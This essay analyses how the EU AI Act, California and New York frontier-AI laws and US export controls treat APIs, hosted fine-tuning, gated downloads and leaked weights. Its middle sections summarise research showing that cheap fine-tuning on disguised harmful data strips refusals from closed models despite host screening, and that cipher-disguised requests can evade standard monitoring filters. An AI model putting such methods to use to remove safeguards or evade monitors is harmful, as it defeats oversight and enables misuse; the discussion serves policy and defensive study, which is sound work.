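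A foreign customer who downloads a private Tinker adapter from American servers receives a file, and publishing the base model doesn't also publish the adapter. The transfer is therefore an export, though it would rarely need a licence. If BIS started enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule's allowance for tuning published weights should cover nearly every such adapter.

The Remote Access Security Act could bring this kind of tuning under export controls through the chips it runs on. BIS already controls advanced AI chips, and the bill would let it regulate remote access to any item subject to the EAR. A foreign customer who tunes a published model on someone else's chips could then need a licence to use the chips, even though the model itself is exempt.

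## How do the EU AI Act and US state laws classify these forms of access?

Under the EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York, a developer's main duties begin when it makes a model available to others, whether through an API or as a download. These laws therefore cover hosted models even if their weights are private. Openness matters mainly because the EU Act gives open models a limited exemption, which a developer usually loses if it restricts who may hold the weights.

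### Placing a model on the EU market

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count, which probably excludes AlphaFold 3.

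A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The guidelines list APIs, cloud services, chatbots, downloads from a public repository and copies installed on a customer's own machines as ways to do this. Hosted fine-tuning falls under APIs because customers reach the model through one. Offering DeepSeek's R1 as a free download and offering GPT-4.1 through a paid API both count as placing a model on the market.

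The EU AI Act also covers models used only inside the company if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

Research access can fall outside the EU AI Act in two ways. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer that lets evaluators test an unreleased model probably hasn't placed it on the market. The Act also doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as the European Commission notes in its FAQ. This second exclusion depends on why the developer made the model, so a company that gives academics a research-only copy of a model it also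 sells can't rely on it.

A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. A company that ignores this exclusion and builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. Meta's terms for the Llama 4 image models may not meet this requirement, because they still allow foreign companies to sell products in the EU that contain the models.

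### Which gated downloads keep the open-source exemption?

Article 53(2) and a matching clause in Article 54 exempt some providers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since open weights reveal little about either.

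To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also make the weights and information about the model's architecture and use public, and can't charge for the model. A closed model behind a fine-tuning API doesn't qualify because its weights aren't public.

Gating a model's weights doesn't automatically end the exemption. The European Commission interprets the right of access as belonging to "anyone interested", but accepts reasonable safety and security measures such as "user verification processes", provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The Commission's guidelines don't discuss whether weights behind such a check are still publicly available, but permission to verify users would serve little purpose if they weren't.

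The Commission also treats a demand for personal data like a demand for payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A publisher that collects email addresses through Hugging Face's ordinary gate and adds them to a marketing list would lose the exemption, even if it approved every request automatically.

Many gated models don't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because of their licences. The guidelines list four disqualifying terms: restrictions to research or noncommercial use, bans on redistribution, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The Llama licence sets extra conditions above 700 million users, so it doesn't qualify, no matter how easy the weights are to download.

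The guidelines are less clear on whether a licence may forbid dangerous uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms, but a later one permits specific safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular users. A narrow ban on building weapons would probably be acceptable because the later paragraph deals directly with safety, but a long list of prohibited industries would be harder to defend.

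The table applies these rules to models without systemic risk.

| Gated download | Does the provider keep the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Click to accept a permissive licence | Yes |
| Form with automatic approval, permissive licence | Yes, if the developer uses the data only for security |
| Identity check open to everyone, permissive licence | Probably, on the same condition |
| Staff choose applicants by employer or research project | Probably not, because access isn't open to anyone interested |
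| Applicants from some countries refused | Probably not, though a refusal that sanctions law requires may not be unfair |
| Research-only licence | No |
| Contract that forbids sharing the weights | No |
| Llama licence | No |

A developer therefore can't use a gate to contain the weights and still keep the exemption, because it must let recipients redistribute the model.

A provider can sell related services and keep the exemption if customers can use the model without them. For example, Thinking Machines charges for tuning Inkling on Tinker, but anyone can download Inkling's weights and train them elsewhere. By contrast, a provider that offers a model only on its own paid platform is charging for access.

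### What systemic risk changes

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Even a fully permissive licence would not exempt a model of that size from the three duties.

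Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and leaks. Separately, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Protection against theft makes sense for a hosted model or a restricted download. Once anyone can download the weights, there is no secret copy to protect, and the provider has to reduce risk mostly before release.

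A provider can dispute the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards, which the Commission treats as ways of managing the risk. By that reasoning, a provider couldn't avoid the classification by gating the weights or keeping them on its own servers.

Availability can still affect a model's classification, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The count includes API customers, so a closed model can reach that number without anyone receiving the weights.

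The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

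Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will have retired from its own API by then. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so the 2027 deadline can cover a release with a new name.

### When does a fine-tuning customer become the provider?

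Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model counts as the modified model's provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a customer tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each and makes three passes over them, or 1.5 million tokens in all. The job takes

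6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹ weights) × (1.5 × 10⁶ tokens) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of the original compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The job would have to be more than three million times larger to reach it, which means training on five trillion tokens.

Customers of closed models usually don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. If GPT-4.1 had a trillion weights, the same job would take 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/370,000 of the higher threshold and 1/3,700 of the lower one. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more compute because the model also has to generate the replies it learns from, but even a job a thousand times larger would fall short of both thresholds.

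The Commission expects that few modifications now make the modifier a provider. Modifiers who do become providers need to document only their own changes and training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case they also take on the Article 55 duties.

Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, a job far smaller than the one above. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, makes a similar criticism, that small fine-tuning jobs can materially change what a model does. Someone who strips the refusals from a very capable model has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. The guidelines allow for that argument because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers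 "specifically when" they pass that threshold, which suggests that officials won't often look below it.

### Who answers for the tuned model?

If the customer isn't the provider, the original provider usually remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this because the guidelines don't address smaller modifications. The law firm sees an exception when a customer places the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark.

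That exception probably doesn't cover every product sold under the customer's brand. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* discusses a company that builds a model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. That company is subject to separate rules as the provider of an AI system, and modest fine-tuning doesn't by itself make it the provider of the underlying model. The exception fits better when a company offers the tuned model itself to other businesses as its own.

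Control of the weights is a further reason to hold the original provider responsible for hosted fine-tuning. A footnote in the guidelines says such control may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model through an API. When OpenAI tunes GPT-4.1 for a customer, it controls the weights and runs the training. If that makes OpenAI the modifier, the tuned version is part of the same model, and OpenAI must still update its documentation and manage systemic risk.

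The footnote is less helpful when the host didn't develop the model. Google lets customers tune Llama 3.1 on its machines, so Google controls the tuned weights, not Meta or the customer. The guidelines don't address this arrangement. Google could count as a modifier, but a typical tuning job would fall far below the threshold, so Meta would again be the provider.

Orrick's reading is harder to defend for downloads, because Meta can't see most of the versions people make from its weights, and it would be odd to hold it responsible for each one. The guidelines suggest a more limited duty. They make the modifier responsible for large modifications, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will change the risk. It follows that the provider of a model with systemic risk should plan for smaller changes it can foresee, such as someone fine-tuning the model on a few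 examples to remove its refusals.

All of this could change, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists no amended version.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

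The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the Act, a developer deploys such a model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Inference customers use the model, fine-tuning customers also modify it, and people who download the weights can copy it. A single outside recipient is enough, so a release is still a deployment even if its gate is highly selective.

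The definition of deployment excludes access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the frontier model, so METR and Transluce can examine an unreleased OpenAI model without triggering a report. The exception doesn't cover all research access. A biologist who uses early access to design experiments is neither developing nor evaluating the model, so that access is probably a deployment. A release like the first LLaMA's would be harder to classify, because some researchers wanted to test the model and others used it to build something new.

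A company that deploys no models must still comply with part of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the safety framework the law requires must also assess catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act "closely tracks" California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It uses the same compute threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, now identifies large developers by revenue.

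*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, quotes New York's Act as covering frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. That wording doesn't require public weights, so it covers hosted models. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so the exception for evaluators probably works much as it does in California.

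New York doesn't treat companies as frontier developers if they only use or host someone else's model, or build applications on it through an API, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That list doesn't mention fine-tuning. Davis Polk notes that both states count compute from the original training and later fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a customer who adds 9 × 10¹⁸ operations to a model that already took 1.1 × 10²⁶ has trained a frontier model.

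Lawmakers probably did not want that result. A customer of a hosted service can argue that the host did the training and holds the weights, but someone who tunes a downloaded model cannot. The EU's one-third threshold avoids this problem because it counts only the compute the modifier adds.

It's also unclear when a fine-tuned model counts as "substantially modified" and needs its own report in California. A developer that changes a model for all its users may have to publish one. If every customer's fine-tuning job could require a report, a host might have to describe thousands of private models on its website. The wording fits the developer's own releases better, although a host that lets one customer remove most refusals has arguably made a substantially different model available to that customer.

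The table shows how the EU Act and SB 53 treat each form of access to a model large enough for both laws to cover. The EU Act presumes that a model of that size has systemic risk, so even offering it as an open download normally does not exempt it.

| Form of access | On the EU market? | Deployed in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference API | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download | Yes, if part of a commercial activity | Yes, even with one outside recipient |
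| Evaluation before release | Probably not | No |
| Early access for other research | Depends on the purpose and whether the supply is commercial | Probably yes |
| Open download | Yes, if part of a commercial activity | Yes |

Whether either law applies doesn't depend on NTIA's concept of wide availability or the export rules' concept of publication. A developer therefore can't argue that its model is too closed to be covered, and officials don't have to set a threshold number of recipients. But the same trigger covers an API that the developer can shut off and downloaded weights that it can't take back. Any difference in how the two are treated has to come from the developer's risk assessment, and neither the EU guidelines nor California's definition of "deploy" indicates how much reversibility should matter in that assessment.

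## Where should availability-based rules place each form of access?

No single definition of "available" suits every rule, because some rules get stricter as a model becomes easier to get, while others stop applying. Hosted fine-tuning is the hardest form to place because it can let the public alter a model, and perhaps remove its refusals, but the host keeps the weights and can end the service. Rules against irreversible release should depend mainly on who holds the weights, while duties to prevent misuse can reasonably cover hosted fine-tuning too.

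### Availability works in two directions

NTIA was concerned about wider availability because a developer can't take back weights it has released. Congress could act on that concern by requiring developers to get a licence before making a dangerous model widely available. If officials then decided that a fine-tuning API made a model "available", the host would need a licence to offer that API.

Calling the same API "available" would tighten the first rule but loosen export law, because publishing an item removes it from export control. If the Commerce Department decided that the API made the model "published", any export control on its weights would lapse, and the developer could send them to a foreign buyer without a licence even though the public had never had them.

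The export exemption exists partly because controls on public information achieve little. Castro gives the example of PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann published in 1991, when the US restricted exports of encryption that strong. The government investigated Zimmermann but eventually dropped the case. In Castro's account, officials came to accept that criminals could get such software regardless of the law. Harvard Law Review adds a constitutional reason, that the exemption protects free access to information.

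Neither reason applies well to hosted fine-tuning. A host can still cut off access, as Anthropic did within hours of the June 2026 order, and outsiders can't study or republish weights they don't have. It is therefore consistent to count a fine-tuning API as available when imposing a duty and as unavailable when granting an exemption.

Making an exemption too broad is also a worse mistake than making a duty too broad. Officials can narrow a duty later, but weights may leave the country under an exemption before anyone corrects it, and officials can't get them back.

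### Four tests

Under a **possession test**, a model is available once people outside the developer hold its weights. The main reason for this test is that a host's safeguards are usually easy to remove once people can download the weights, as CNAS (2024), a US security think tank, told NTIA.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that licences do little to make up for this loss of control. It cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade, and concludes that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions. The possession test follows that reasoning and is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't account for what customers can do to a model they never hold.

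Under a reach test, availability depends on how many people can get access, with or without the weights. Hugging Face comes closest to defending this test. It told NTIA that a service's risks, even when controlled, can exceed those of open models if enough people use it. Suppose one in a million users of a hosted model does serious harm with it, compared with one in 10,000 users of an open model. If the hosted model has 50 million users and the open model has 100,000, the hosted model leads to 50 cases of harm and the open model to 10.

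Hugging Face didn't want availability measured by a simple count of users. Such a count treats people who query a model the same as people who retrain it, so the most popular chatbot would rank as the most available model.

Under a **usable capability** test, a model is available if the public can obtain its abilities without its safeguards, by any route. The reasoning comes from Stanford HAI, which says that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model much closer to an open one in risk, and advises policymakers to focus on how people use models instead of on whether the weights are open.

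*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting the distribution of weights does not address the underlying problem, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But the test is hard to limit, because clever prompts sometimes get past a model's safeguards without fine-tuning. A strict version of the test could therefore count an ordinary inference API as well.

A regulator could instead record each property of an arrangement separately, such as who holds the weights and whether the company can withdraw access. Solaiman and colleagues provide a basis for this by treating fine-tuning, eligibility, scale and the ability to manage misuse as distinct variables. The Abundance Institute expects dozens or even hundreds of variations in model openness.

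A single scale of openness, such as the one SIIA described to NTIA, would rank weights sent to a few laboratories as more open than a fine-tuning service with a million customers. Scoring each property separately avoids this, but developers would find separate scores harder to follow unless the rule stated which property triggered which duty.

### Does a tunable model come with an unsafe twin?

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues make the fullest case for the capability test in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). They argue that, until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning, releasing a tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with any harmful request. Their argument depends on four premises.

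**Customers can remove a hosted model's refusals, even when the host screens their data.** Researchers fine-tuned nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon, which hosted the Claude model, but Google's service did not. The researchers then gave the tuned models 60 harmful requests and scored the replies from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). Models tuned with the most effective method consistently scored close to 1.

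They also tried several strong jailbreaks, prompts written to get past safeguards, on models they had not fine-tuned. The scores stayed below 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 for the other models, compared with 0.8 or more after the most effective fine-tuning. A regulator could use this gap to limit the capability test, counting a model as available without safeguards only if people can get consistently useful answers to harmful requests.

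**Fine-tuned models mostly keep their abilities.** Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a broad test of academic knowledge. Three scored about as well after fine-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The 2023 experiment on GPT-4 had also found a small loss.

**Hosts have no reliable defence.** Murphy and colleagues say that none of the many proposed methods for making safeguards resist fine-tuning has proved robust. An attacker needs only one way of disguising harmful data that the host fails to recognise. The attacks on closed models cost about $50 per job on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

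**Whoever makes the twin can go on using it.** The researchers do not argue for this separately, but a successful experiment doesn't amount to a release without it. Their results support it to some extent, because the tuned closed models answered the test requests while running on the hosts' machines. But the test had only 60 questions, and a host would have more chance to notice weeks of work on an attack.

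The researchers also acknowledge that their scores measure whether an answer was direct, specific and convincing, not whether it was correct, and that nearly all the tests involved questions and answers rather than agents that carry out tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tuned models will try to help with crimes than that they are able to.

#### Monitoring, withdrawal and the range of models

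The host can still monitor how people use a hosted twin, which it can't do with an open one. But monitoring can fail when people disguise their requests, as the standard filter did in the cipher experiments, although a probe of the model's internal activity did far better. How closely a hosted twin resembles an open one therefore depends partly on which monitor the host uses.

A host can also withdraw the twin. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of both models, but anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still repeat the 2023 experiment on it. A defender of the twin argument could reply that the shutdown is routine and comes three years after the experiment. A host can act much faster once it learns of misuse, but the argument is about misuse it hasn't noticed.

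*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, but says that doing so is far cheaper and can't be reversed when the weights are public. The available prices don't clearly support the claim about cost. The paper cites a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, but removing most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's API cost less than $0.20. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but Stanford HAI found that removing safeguards was just as easy and affordable with closed models. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason than cost to treat open weights differently.

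A third objection is that the closed models the public can fine-tune are no longer the leading ones, so their twins add little to what open-weight models already offer. This greatly reduces the present danger, but the argument still applies to any model that can be fine-tuned. Murphy and colleagues found that newer models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones, so hosts can't assume the problem will fade.

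The argument therefore shows that a fine-tuning service may let the public rent an unsafe model until the host notices. This supports the researchers' own recommendation that, before releasing a tunable model, a developer should test what it could do with its safeguards removed and show that even then it couldn't cause severe harm. It doesn't support treating the weights as published, because renting a model differs from having a permanent copy.

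### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five arrangements for a model capable enough to be worth regulating. The threshold for reach is 10,000 people who could get access on the terms offered. This is one of the figures NTIA suggested in its request for comment.

| Arrangement | Possession: do outsiders hold the weights? | Reach: can 10,000 people get access? | Usable capability: can the public get the model without safeguards? | Separate scores |
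|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click licence gate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone can hold and alter the model; no monitoring or recall |
| Weights approved for 200 laboratories | Yes | Depends on whether the rule counts laboratories or staff | No, unless they leak | Few users with full control; no reliable monitoring or recall |
| Closed fine-tuning service open to anyone with a payment card | No | Yes | Probably, until the host notices | Many users can alter the model; the host monitors use and can withdraw access |
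| Open-weight tuning service with downloadable results | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same as an open download, but with easier tuning |
| Downloadable adapter for a base model nobody outside holds | Only the adapter, which is useless alone | No | No | Customers hold a file they can't run |

Under all the tests, a model behind the one-click gate counts as available. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, describes a Swiss model whose Hugging Face gate records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the gate hardly limits who can get the model.

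The possession and capability tests differ most on the 200 laboratories and the closed fine-tuning service. The possession test counts only the laboratories' model as available, while the capability test probably counts only the fine-tuning service's. Each laboratory has a permanent copy that it can retrain unobserved. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. The fine-tuning service lets far more people alter the model, including people nobody has vetted, but the host can monitor and stop them.

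The right classification depends on the rule's purpose. If officials want to keep weights from spreading irreversibly, the laboratories pose the greater danger, and the rule should require them to store the weights securely. The fine-tuning service is the greater concern if the aim is to keep strangers from misusing the model.

Both arrangements differ from publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to consider verified downloads for advanced models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. They point to biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which admit only trusted researchers and hold them to security standards. A rule that treated verified downloads as public releases would discourage developers from offering them.

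For the laboratories, the result of the reach test depends on the unit of counting. There are only 200 laboratories, but if each gives access to 50 staff, 10,000 people can use the weights. A rule would have to specify whether it counts institutions, people or accounts.

Availability-based rules place an open-weight tuning service according to its base model, which the public already has. But a service such as Tinker also handles difficult work, including scheduling jobs and allocating processors, as InfoQ explains. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 41 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Those processors would cost about $1 million at the price they give. Training an adapter takes much less memory, and customers can rent hardware, but a service still makes tuning possible for people who couldn't otherwise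 manage it.

Restricting the service would therefore make tuning harder for some people without making the weights less available. Requiring the service to refuse plainly harmful jobs could still make sense, as long as officials don't expect this to stop people who can tune the weights on their own machines.

A possession test should require that outsiders hold enough of the weights to run the model. If any trained weights counted, a customer who downloaded an adapter for a closed model would hold released weights, even though nobody outside the developer could run them.

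Downloading an adapter without its base model is hypothetical for now, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud all keep customers' tuned versions of closed models on their own machines. Saved adapters would add little danger if the base model later leaked. Their holders could use them at once, but anyone with the leaked model could also train a new adapter cheaply.

These results support scoring each property separately, provided that lawmakers attach a specific duty to each one. An exemption such as the one for published items should depend on whether the public has the weights and is free to pass them on. If only a limited group has the weights, security requirements should apply. If unvetted customers can alter a capable model, there should be a duty to test it without its safeguards and monitor its use, even though the host keeps the weights.

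### What can regulators check, and how could companies get round the rules?

Possession is the easiest property to check, because officials can visit a download page, read the licence and try to get the files. But they would need the developer's records to find private transfers, such as copies sent to a foreign partner.

Measuring reach depends mostly on figures from the company. Even an accurate customer count may understate reach, because one business customer of an API can put the model into a product with a million users. A company could also keep its service just below the threshold, or sell through resellers and count each reseller as one customer.

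To apply the capability test, officials or contractors would have to fine-tune the model and check whether it still refuses the requests it refused before. Murphy and colleagues' attacks cost little, which suggests that a regulator could afford this, and the researchers have published tools for testing fine-tuning services. But a result would hold only for one model on one host's service, and only until the host changed its filters. A host could tighten its filters before an official test and relax them afterwards.

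Judging how much harm the tuned model could do is harder. Murphy and colleagues warn that criminals could use a detailed public test of dangerous abilities as an instruction manual. Özcan and colleagues suggest that governments pair their AI safety institutes with national security agencies, which could use classified information in the tests. Developers would then have to accept some verdicts without seeing all the evidence.

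Regulators also need to check each host separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists GPT-5 as its example of a model that users can fine-tune through an API, although only customers Microsoft approves can do so. A regulator that relied on the report's table could wrongly conclude that the public can fine-tune GPT-5.

Rules based on who possesses the weights also have a loophole. A company could keep the weights and let customers train the model however they liked, with little monitoring. Those customers would have nearly as much freedom as people who download a model, but the company would avoid every duty that depends on releasing weights. A separate duty for companies that host models would close this loophole.

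Exemptions need the most protection from arrangements that fall short of publishing the weights. At present, a developer that publishes its weights to escape export controls also gives them to its competitors, which discourages abuse of the exemption. If a paid fine-tuning service counted as publication, the developer could escape the controls while keeping the weights to itself.

### What should happen when gated weights leak?

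Suppose one of the 200 laboratories leaks its copy and the files spread by torrent. The model is now available under all the tests, though the developer never decided to release it. If the rule depends only on whether the public can get the weights, the developer may gain an exemption because of the leak. Lawmakers can prevent this by granting exemptions only for deliberate releases.

The developer and officials should still treat the weights as public when they assess risk, because keeping the model's old classification won't recover the copies. The developer might need to warn the companies and agencies most at risk, for example if the model is good at finding software flaws.

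Takedown requests may still limit the damage, depending on the model's size. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal request can have some effect. Removing a small model from websites does little to stop people who already run it on their own computers. A rule could therefore require faster action against copies of a large model without assuming that anyone can recall them all.

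### What would strict rules cost?

Researchers would lose most from a rule that treated every transfer of weights as a public release. Developers could avoid the rule's duties by offering only an API, which isn't enough for much of the research on models' internals. Hugging Face argues that giving more varied groups access can make models safer, especially if they include organisations independent of the developer.

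Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without getting its raw weights. They acknowledge that such systems need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. A large company can afford these more easily than a university group that wants to share a model. Vetting also has less visible drawbacks. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects researchers by field may exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw, and that checking users' eligibility raises privacy concerns.

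Strict vetting for hosted fine-tuning would affect small firms. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from June 2026, a customer asked Google for approval to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The customer's product conducted real-time interviews and needed fast replies, and they had already tried everything possible with prompts. Google made tuning of that model generally available in October. A wait of several months could seriously harm a company with a single product, while a larger company could work on something else in the meantime.

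Strict national rules may also lead customers to switch to foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the June order, and advertised that customers anywhere could use it. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

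The order can't explain most of that growth, because the article appeared less than three weeks after the order. Z.ai must also have built its model before the order, whatever it said in its advertising. Still, the figures show that many customers already had a substitute when Commerce cut off access. Customers who are refused fine-tuning by an American host can likewise tune a Chinese open-weight model.
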